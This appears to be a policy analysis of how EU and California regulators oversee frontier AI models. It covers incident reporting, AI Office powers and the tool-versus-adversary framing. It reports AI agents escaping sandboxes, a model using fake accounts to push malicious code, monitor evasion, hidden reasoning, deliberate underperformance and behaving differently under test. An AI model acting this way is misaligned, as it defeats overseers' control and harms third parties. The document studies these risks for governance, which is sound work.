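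A narrower rule could avoid most of this. Developers might send a full report only when an agent got past a safeguard, and periodic totals for blocked attempts. The break-ins Anthropic found when it reviewed its own tests amounted to about one in 47,000 runs. Near misses would be more common, but a well-chosen threshold could still keep the number of reports low enough for officials to read them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will affect how California manages AI risks for years.

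Reporting figures would help set that threshold. The annual reports that Cal OES must publish from January 2027 may provide the first official totals. In the EU, public information comes mainly from individual cases, such as OpenAI's reports on Hugging Face and the German wiki. Those cases do not show how many reports the AI Office receives or how many incidents companies decide not to report.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a detailed report could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. Existing laws offer some protection. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests and requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before sending them to other government bodies, according to CounselStack. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover information that companies send the AI Office under the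 Code. But GovAI wants the whole industry to learn from incidents, so an authority would need to separate the technical warning from the details that could help an attacker.

Companies may also fear that a candid report will be used as evidence against them, a realistic concern after California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. GovAI proposes testing a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that report early and honestly. A sensible version would stop the state from penalising a company merely for what it disclosed about a near miss. If the company failed to fix the problem, the state could still act, and the company would remain responsible for any harm that followed.

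## Who enforces: the AI Office, national authorities and California

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU. The AI Office had gained its enforcement powers three weeks earlier. Because the oversight duties have been postponed, these requests are the best evidence so far of how the EU enforces its rules on control.

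### What the AI Office asked, and what followed

Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the EU had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Much of the requested information concerned copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

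Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the safety questions two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered three subjects:

- **Security.** The Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models, both online and physically, against theft by people or by AI.
- **External evaluation.** It asked how much access outside evaluators get and what companies do with safety recommendations from outside.
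- **Monitoring of use.** It asked how companies keep track of what people do with a model after its release.

In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is close to the Code of Practice, which tells companies to treat the model itself as a possible insider threat.

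Virkkunen at first said only that some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions, and that the Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them. In an October interview, she named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

Foo (2026) reported in July that both named companies had told the Commission about their models' break-ins before making the break-ins public. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found those documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises.

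According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It can compare OpenAI's answer with the company's documentation for GPT-6 Astra. Martino Lena notes that this documentation described monitoring the model's reasoning as harder and less reliable than before, and that OpenAI released the model anyway.

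On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of the two companies could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg dates the requests to October, not August. The August date is more reliable for the first round because it comes from an adviser to the recipients and fits Virkkunen's statement on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The October date may refer to the follow-up questions.

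### From a request to a fine

Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to enforce the duties of model providers, which it does through the AI Office. Suppose that in late 2027 the AI Office suspects that the San Francisco laboratory's new model can copy its own weights to outside servers. The suspicion might come from a complaint under Article 89 by a downstream provider such as the Munich firm, or from an alert under Article 90 by the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office.

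The AI Office would probably start by asking for documents and test results under Article 91. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. Euractiv reports that if the laboratory does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. The Commission can also fine a laboratory for an incomplete or misleading answer.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model itself, after consulting the member states' representatives on the AI Board. It can do so to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

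The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the servers that host it, and for the ability to change the model's state while testers interact with it. It can also ask for every level of access that the laboratory's own employees have. Without such access, tests for loss of control could be misleading, because testers who can only send prompts may not notice that a model is underperforming on purpose.

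The Commission can also require the laboratory to stop logging the Commission's visits, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This makes it harder for the laboratory to see which tests the AI Office uses and train its next model to pass them. But without those logs, the laboratory might also fail to notice a thief, or the model, tampering with the servers.

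The AI Office can bring in outside experts. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert but have no veto. Independent experts may be hard to find. For example, METR's Hjalmar Wijk is on the European Commission's list of Scientific Panel members, whom the Commission can appoint directly. OpenAI gave him access for his investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the Commission would have to decide whether that investigation affected his independence.

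If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the laboratory to add safeguards. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability, or require the laboratory to withdraw or recall it. The laboratory can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can act on initial evidence of an infringement, before a full investigation, and order interim measures that keep the model off the market.

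These are the "bans" in Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), which reports the EU's claim that its law is strong enough. They are powers over the market, so a recall would take the model away from the Munich firm and its customers but would not by itself make the laboratory stop running a copy in San Francisco. If the model was dangerous mainly because of what it could do on the laboratory's own network, the AI Office would have to rely on its power to require safeguards.

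Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a laboratory with $3 billion in revenue, the maximum is about $90 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can then see the documents the findings rely on, although some confidential ones are restricted to its outside lawyers and experts. Article 94 adds procedural rights, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

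The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company gave it misleading information or broke its commitments, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The last ground is useful for AI because new tools can change what an old model can do.

Any fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would face legal objections. One is the dispute over research and unreleased models. Another is that the known attacks took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine. The companies could argue that it may fine them only for what they did from that date, such as continuing to use inadequate safeguards or giving incomplete answers. Uuk reports that The Future Society and other organisations have urged EU leaders in an open letter to use every available power, up to market removal and fines. By early December the Commission had publicly used only its power to request information.

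### Article 75 and the division between authorities

The AI Office supervises every provider of a general-purpose model. It also has exclusive competence over some AI *systems*, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 75* page. These are systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, whoever made the model. National market surveillance authorities supervise all other AI systems.

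National authorities keep four kinds of system even if one company made everything:

- systems related to products under Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices;
- systems in critical infrastructure;
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and some financial institutions;
- systems used in the administration of justice.

The AI Office has exclusive competence over a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. An ordinary business that uses AI therefore stays under its national authority.

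The table applies these rules to recruitment and police systems in 2028, when the oversight duties for both will be in force.

| Situation | Who examines the model | Who examines the system's design | Who examines the deployer's oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory sells its own recruitment assistant to the supermarket chain | AI Office | AI Office | French authority |
| The laboratory uses that assistant to hire staff in Dublin | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |
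| The Munich firm sells the chain a tool built on the laboratory's model | AI Office | German or French authority | French authority |
| A Paris software firm sells the French police a tool built on the laboratory's model | AI Office | French authority | French authority |

If the laboratory makes the whole assistant itself, the AI Office would check whether the assistant lets a recruiter override a ranking, as Article 14 requires. The French authority would check whether the chain gave its recruiter enough time and authority to do so. A single authority would check both only if the laboratory used the assistant for its own recruiting.

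The AI Office has no direct power over the Munich firm's tool. The German authority can examine it because the firm is based in Germany, and the French authority can because the firm sells it in France. If the laboratory later bought the Munich firm, supervision would pass to the AI Office on the day the two became one corporate group, even if the software stayed the same.

Suppose the police tool assesses how reliable evidence is, which Annex III lists as a high-risk use. Under Article 74, the national authority for police systems is normally a data protection authority or an equally independent body. Before using the tool, the police, as a public body, have to assess its effect on fundamental rights, describe their human oversight measures and notify the authority of the results. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.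 The supermarket chain generally has no duty to carry out such an assessment for its ranking tool.

The police case is less clear if the laboratory makes the tool itself. The exception covers systems *provided by* law enforcement authorities, and here the police only use the system. On a literal reading, the AI Office would examine the laboratory's design, and the French authority would examine what officers do with it. But the exception also refers to Article 74(6), which in the original Act concerned financial institutions, so its wording is a weak guide to what legislators intended. They may have meant to leave all police systems to national authorities. Either way, the AI Office needs the national authority's help for any action that involves access to police data or systems.

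### How information moves between authorities

After the recruitment agent in Lyon recorded false approvals, the French authority could interview the recruiter and the German authority could examine the agent's permissions, but the AI Office would hold any Model Report on the underlying model.

Under Article 75(3), a national authority can ask the AI Office for help if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The authority must first have made all appropriate efforts to get that information. The AI Office then has up to 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Under Article 88, a national authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over models, for example to run an evaluation.

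Both routes begin only when someone at the national authority suspects the model. If the French inspector concludes that a software bug caused the false approvals, the authority can close the case without using either. Article 75(3) also would not apply after an accident with a coding agent outside every high-risk category, because it covers only investigations of high-risk systems.

A national authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into a suspected infringement involving a system that the Office supervises. The Office must give the request "utmost account" and reply within four months, saying whether it will act and, if not, why. That is a long time compared with the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents spent five days outside their sandbox. The Office can act sooner, but the deadline doesn't require it to.

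Incident reports are handled differently. If the laboratory's own recruitment assistant caused a serious incident in Lyon, the laboratory would report it to the AI Office, which would forward the report to the authority in the country where the laboratory or its legal representative is based. For an American company with a representative in Dublin, that would be the Irish authority. The provision does not mention the country where the harm occurred, so the French authority might have to rely on the supermarket chain to report the incident.

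Businesses and individuals can also start an inquiry. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three confidential channels: a complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises, a channel for downstream providers to complain about a model's provider, and a tool for whistleblowers who work with providers. The Munich firm could use the second to complain about the laboratory. The recruiter in Lyon can't easily use any of them, because she neither works with a provider nor uses a system that the AI Office supervises. She would have to go to the French authority, which may not know how to treat a falsified approval.

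### Staff, experts and national authorities

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen quoted in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

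The Code's drafters expected the systemic-risk rules to cover 5 to 15 providers. Forty people working on nothing else would come to about three to eight per provider. That is enough to read Model Reports and ask good questions, but probably too few to investigate several incidents on the scale of the Hugging Face attack at once.

The Scientific Panel adds expertise but little full-time labour. Its 60 members are independent experts, most of them academics, who serve two-year terms in a personal capacity. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, on whether people can still monitor advanced models, and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. It met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel can alert the AI Office to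 a risk, which is valuable when a company plays down that risk in its own report, but it cannot issue orders.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted criticism in Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The open letter to EU leaders calls for more capacity to check what providers declare about themselves, such as compute use and test results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena. Inspectors based in the laboratories would see much more than a written answer can convey, but even two at each of ten companies would take half the current safety unit.

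Less is known about the national authorities. Member states had to designate them by 2 August 2025. In its announcement on enforcement a year later, the Commission did not say how many member states had a working authority, only that effective enforcement depends on governments designating their authorities properly and giving them adequate resources. Until they do, there may be no authority able to act on a complaint about the supermarket chain's use of AI, even though the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules already apply.

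### California's two offices

In California, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives companies' reports, and the attorney general enforces SB 53. The law allows but does not require Cal OES to share incident reports with other state agencies, so a report may not reach the attorney general's office.

| | EU rules for models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | Cal OES |
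| Who enforces | AI Office | Attorney general, through the courts |
| Can the state test the model? | Yes | SB 53 gives no such power |
| Can it keep the model off the market? | Yes | SB 53 gives no such power |
| Maximum penalty for the San Francisco laboratory | About $90 million | $1 million per violation |

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a penalty case under SB 53. The attorney general's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws. State officials had already said that SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack, so a penalty for failing to report it would have been difficult to obtain. A case about OpenAI's framework would have required showing that the company had broken a specific promise. The older laws may also offer a better remedy. The attorney general is asking for an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, while SB 53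 provides only for a civil penalty.

The suit shows that a state can act after a loss of control without a specialised AI regulator. But a court case begins after the damage, and judges may take years to decide whether a company's testing was reasonable. The AI Office can ask for the same test results before anything goes wrong.

California has no equivalent of the Article 75(3) route either. If a ranking tool discriminated against applicants in Sacramento, the state's Civil Rights Department could investigate the employer under discrimination law. SB 53 gives the department no procedure for obtaining the developer's assessments of the model, so it would have to rely on its general powers to demand evidence.

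### Central enforcement and the gaps it leaves

The argument for supervising models centrally is strong. A laboratory's model is the same in every EU member state, so 27 national evaluations would repeat the same work and might contradict each other. Few people can evaluate a frontier model for self-copying or deliberate underperformance, and most governments could not hire a team of them. A central office also sees every company's reports, so it has the best chance of noticing that models from two laboratories are failing in the same way.

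The same argument does not apply to the people who use AI. To judge whether a recruiter in Lyon has the authority to override an AI system's ranking, an inspector needs to understand French employment practice and perhaps visit the workplace. Article 75 leaves that work to national authorities, which seems right.

Authorities may miss a failure of control that begins in the model if each sees only part of it. Falsified approvals, for example, could look like a personnel problem in Lyon, a permissions problem in Munich and a low-severity test result in San Francisco, and each authority could treat its own part as minor.

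The exception for critical infrastructure divides supervision of the kind of system whose loss of control could hurt the most people. If a laboratory used its own model to build and sell an agent that controls a town's water supply, the AI Office would examine the model and a national authority would examine the agent. There is a reason for the exception, since national authorities know the sector and can reach the site quickly.

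Giving the AI Office all enforcement would be a poor solution, because its staff of about 140 would have to supervise millions of ordinary users. Requiring national authorities to share specific facts with it would take much less work. An authority that found a system had ignored a stop command, or had recorded an approval that no one gave, could tell the AI Office within a few days, without having to show first that the model was at fault. The AI Office could then compare the case with others from the same model, though it would still need enough staff to read the notices.

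## AI as a supervised tool and AI as a possible adversary

An inspector investigating the false approvals in Lyon would probably first check for a software bug or a careless recruiter, because Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act mainly concern failures of that kind. An AI Office official handling the same case would also have to ask whether the model had produced the false record to get past the approval step. The inspector would be treating the AI as a supervised tool and the official would be treating it as a possible adversary, although no law sets out either view directly.

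The oversight rules treat AI as a tool that sometimes errs and a person as the safeguard. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as regulating AI "through a product-safety lens". Article 14 covers faults in the product, as well as people misreading it, relying on it too heavily or using it for the wrong job. It does not address whether the product behaves differently during an inspection, because ordinary products don't.

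The loss-of-control rules account for the possibility that a model will deceive people, resist their attempts to change it or evade their control. Developers have to take this possibility seriously even if they do not believe their models do any of these things, so they can conclude less from a good test result.

| | Supervised tool | Possible adversary |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | A wrong score, a misread score, a recruiter who accepts every ranking | The model misleads people, resists correction or gets past a control, even if it does its task well |
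| What evidence shows safety | Accuracy tests, trial runs, few complaints | Limits on what the model can do when it tries, and safeguards that hold even if it works against them |
| Who can gather the evidence | The Munich firm and the supermarket chain | Mainly the laboratory, the evaluators it admits and the AI Office |
| Remedy | Override the result, train the staff, correct or suspend the tool | Retrain the model, restrict its access, hold it back or withdraw it |

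An agent could fill all ten vacancies in Lyon with excellent people but forge one approval. It would have done well as a recruitment tool, but under the Code of Practice the forged approval could be a sign of deception, even if it harmed nobody.

The same test result is also weaker evidence about a possible adversary than about a tool. Suppose a laboratory gives its model 1,000 office tasks and the model never takes a forbidden action. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true rate of forbidden actions is below 3 in 1,000, as long as the tasks resemble real use. But suppose the model recognises 900 of the tasks as tests and always behaves well when it recognises a test. Then only the other 100 tasks provide evidence about real use, and the upper limit rises to 3 in 100. If the model recognises every test, the laboratory learns nothing about its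 behaviour elsewhere, however many more tests of the same kind it runs.

The supermarket chain can count wrong scores by itself, but it cannot examine the model's internal activity. Even specialists depend on the developer's permission. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said this protected confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Readers therefore cannot check much of the assessment.

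### Laws that contain both pictures

California's SB 53 treats AI as both a supervised tool and a possible adversary in its definition of catastrophic risk. The clause on conduct "with no meaningful human oversight" implies that a person watching the system would have been the safeguard. The clause on "evading the control" of a developer or user covers a model that gets past that person.

The AI Act's oversight rules also treat AI, to a small extent, as a possible adversary. Article 14 calls for a stop button, as a machinery law might, but recital 73 adds constraints that the system cannot override, a precaution that an ordinary tool such as a saw would not need. Recital 110, which concerns developers, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This wording suggests both an engineering mistake ("unintended") and a model that might pursue something its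 makers did not want ("alignment").

The Code of Practice combines the views of AI as a tool and as an adversary more deliberately. It defines loss of control by whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and a badly designed control panel could prevent all three. It treats AI as a possible adversary only in the list of sources of loss of control that follows, which includes deception and power-seeking.

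This mixture is practical because people who see something go wrong rarely know the cause at first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, takes a similar approach. According to its *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A supervisor who watches for all three does not have to decide in advance whether the system is error-prone or deceptive.

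### Models that are harder to monitor

AISI's latest evidence suggests that this kind of monitoring is becoming harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2 December 2026) starts from the position that developers cannot yet guarantee how their models will behave, so oversight has to catch what training misses. The usual monitor is another AI model that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties such monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than expected.

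The main results appear in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with below 15% for earlier models.

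These results are mostly about capability. The researchers instructed the models to escape and used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. It refused in 64% of its runs, and the 45% figure excludes those runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about one in six of its runs in the weakest sandbox ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The report gives no figures on how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

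A year earlier, AISI had found that models could deliberately underperform when prompted but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, as CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) noted. The December report went a little further, finding that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网. Anyone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning can catch only what the model writes down.

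### A low risk, for now

Developers have to reach a conclusion despite this uncertainty. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divided its argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour, unknown to the company, was very unlikely. It listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but that review is worth much less if Claude might be an adversary than if it is a tool. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

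In October, METR published an outside opinion by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but made no redactions.

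The review partly supports both sides. Evaluators who take the possibility of an adversarial AI seriously examined one of the most advanced developers and still judged the present danger low. But if a model is safe because it can't do much damage, that reason for safety weakens as the model improves. In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The August finding of low risk is therefore weak evidence that risk will be low a year later.

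### The case for ordinary controls

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of the view of AI as a possible adversary. They still consider AI significant. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, "normal" puts AI alongside electricity and the internet.

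Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing. People who fear superintelligence expect very capable systems to gain power, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing the systems from gaining power, whatever their aims.

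The methods come from older fields. Computer security has "least privilege", which gives each program only the access its task needs. Safety engineering has fail-safes and circuit breakers that stop a process when it crosses a set limit. Designers can make important actions reversible, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can check more capable ones. A lock on the recruitment agent's email account is one such control, and it works equally well whether the model is buggy or scheming.

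Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits and monitoring that call for a human when something looks wrong. They think a recruiter who has to approve every decision will usually become a rubber stamp, or that a competitor with fewer checks will win the business.

They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in the sense that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. The chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth on a given date is similar, because it is really either zero or one and better measurements will settle which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where no amount of measurement will reveal whether it is coming. They also expect ordinary business practice to filter out dangerous systems. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, but its owner would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do.

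They consider deception a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI to detect deception and add several layers of defence outside the model. They recommend policies that build resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they set a high bar for measures that restrict activity before harm occurs, burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking.

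The existing laws meet that test better than one might expect. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency and auditing, and their first essay also endorses incident reports and whistleblower protections. These measures make up much of what the three American states require. The EU's power to withdraw a model is harder to fit with their approach because the AI Office could use it before any harm occurs. But the follow-up is mostly about criminals who misuse AI, where restrictions on the developer fall on someone other than the wrongdoer. When a model escapes from its developer's own test, the developer is the obvious party to regulate.

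### Present harms and convenient excuses

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality, surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than a takeover by machines. Their criticism has some support, because the Code's drafters removed large-scale discrimination from the mandatory list and kept loss of control. But removing loss of control as well would not have made the delayed oversight duties apply any sooner.

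Another objection is that treating AI as an adversary gives companies an excuse. If a cunning model escaped, its developer can look like a victim, and people may ask less about who left the internet connection open. California's legislature barred the legal version of this excuse, the defence that an AI acted autonomously.

However, companies can also use the view of AI as a tool to excuse failures. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later walked the letter back. A configuration error sounds quick to fix, whereas a misaligned model may need retraining, so regulators have reason to distrust whichever explanation costs the company less.

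### Replies to the ordinary-controls view

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI an ordinary tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It suggests that their policy conclusions may still be right for other reasons, so people who disagree about whether AI is a normal technology can still support the same policies.

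The argument about the paperclip robot assumes that a system will show its faults in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones, but a model that can tell a trial from real work might pass every trial. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training, or the newer models may have recognised the test.

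Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, makes a related point about the security measures that laboratories adopted after the summer. She argues that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with AI's capabilities, and that they cannot contain what they cannot detect. A circuit breaker needs a signal to trip it. OpenAI had several signals in the Hugging Face attack but misjudged them, partly through ordinary management failure and partly because the signals were hard to read.

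Competition may also weaken the ordinary controls. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Benton, who was about to join METR, also expects AI agents whose "drives and desires" may differ from those of any human overseer. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that competition can undermine safety and cite steamboats, mines and meatpacking as earlier examples. They propose regulation that makes companies pay for poor safety. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation seems too small to do that.

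### What the 2026 incidents show about intent

It helps to separate the different meanings of intent. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on two scales: how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and how deceptive it was. An agent can score high on the first scale and low on the second, as most agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to have done.

The incidents at Anthropic's evaluation partner are weak evidence of hostile intent by the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins, one more than the company first disclosed. A model that attacks a real company while believing it is in a simulation may just be following instructions, although one model continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.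 This suggests such events are rare, but the search relied partly on Claude, and an earlier automated search had missed the fourth case.

AISI's own incident is harder to explain as a mix-up, because its researchers deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. They asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, XenoSpectrum reports.

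Even so, the model was trying to complete the hacking task it had been given. This case and the Hugging Face attack both show that a model can treat limits people set as obstacles to a task, which is enough to cause harm and to meet the Code's definition of deception. Neither shows a model with a lasting aim of its own, such as gaining power or surviving. Much of the evidence about motives also comes from models' written reasoning, and AISI's December findings give reason to rely on such reasoning less in future.

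AISI responded with measures consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's approach. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, then introduced tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Hugging Face's defences also helped in July, but only after the agents had broken in. Ordinary controls were the right response to both incidents, but the organisations that needed them had left gaps despite having some of the world's best-informed staff.

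### What a laboratory could tell an overseer

The two kinds of rule would work better together if the laboratory's findings reached the people who supervise its model in use. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, treats oversight as three connected jobs: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. In the Lyon example, the laboratory does most of the auditing and the recruiter does part of the monitoring.

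Current law provides only a partial link. The laboratory must give the Munich firm documentation and, from December 2027, the help the firm needs to comply with the Act, but no article expressly requires the laboratory to pass on its loss-of-control assessment. California's transparency reports are open to anyone, including a recruiter in France, but they summarise catastrophic risks and would probably not mention a forged approval.

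The recruiter does not need a 186-page risk report. She needs a few findings that someone has turned into instructions, and the Munich firm is the natural translator because Article 14 already requires it to help her understand the system's limitations. Three invented findings show how this could work:

| What the laboratory found | What the Munich firm could change | What the recruiter could do |
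|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes records steps that it skipped | Take approvals from the recruiter's own login records | Compare a sample with the decisions she remembers making |
| It behaves better when it recognises a test | Check live cases as well as trial CVs | Keep checking as closely after launch as before |
| Its explanations often omit what decided the score | Label the explanations as unreliable | Read the CV before relying on one |

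The recruiter can do all this without deciding whether the model has aims of its own, but the laboratory's warning has to be specific. A warning that "the model may exhibit unexpected behaviour" would protect the laboratory legally more than it would protect applicants, and could shift blame to the supermarket chain without giving it anything to act on. The laboratory could still keep sensitive details secret, because the firm can usually design a check if it knows the type of failure, even if it doesn't know the model's exact method.

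Information could also travel from the supermarket chain back to the laboratory. The chain sees the model doing real work outside tests, for which AISI's December report has no figures. If the chain records its recruiters' decisions separately from the agent's log, it can count how often the two disagree. The chain must warn the Munich firm if it suspects a risk, but no article of the Act expressly requires the firm to tell the laboratory.
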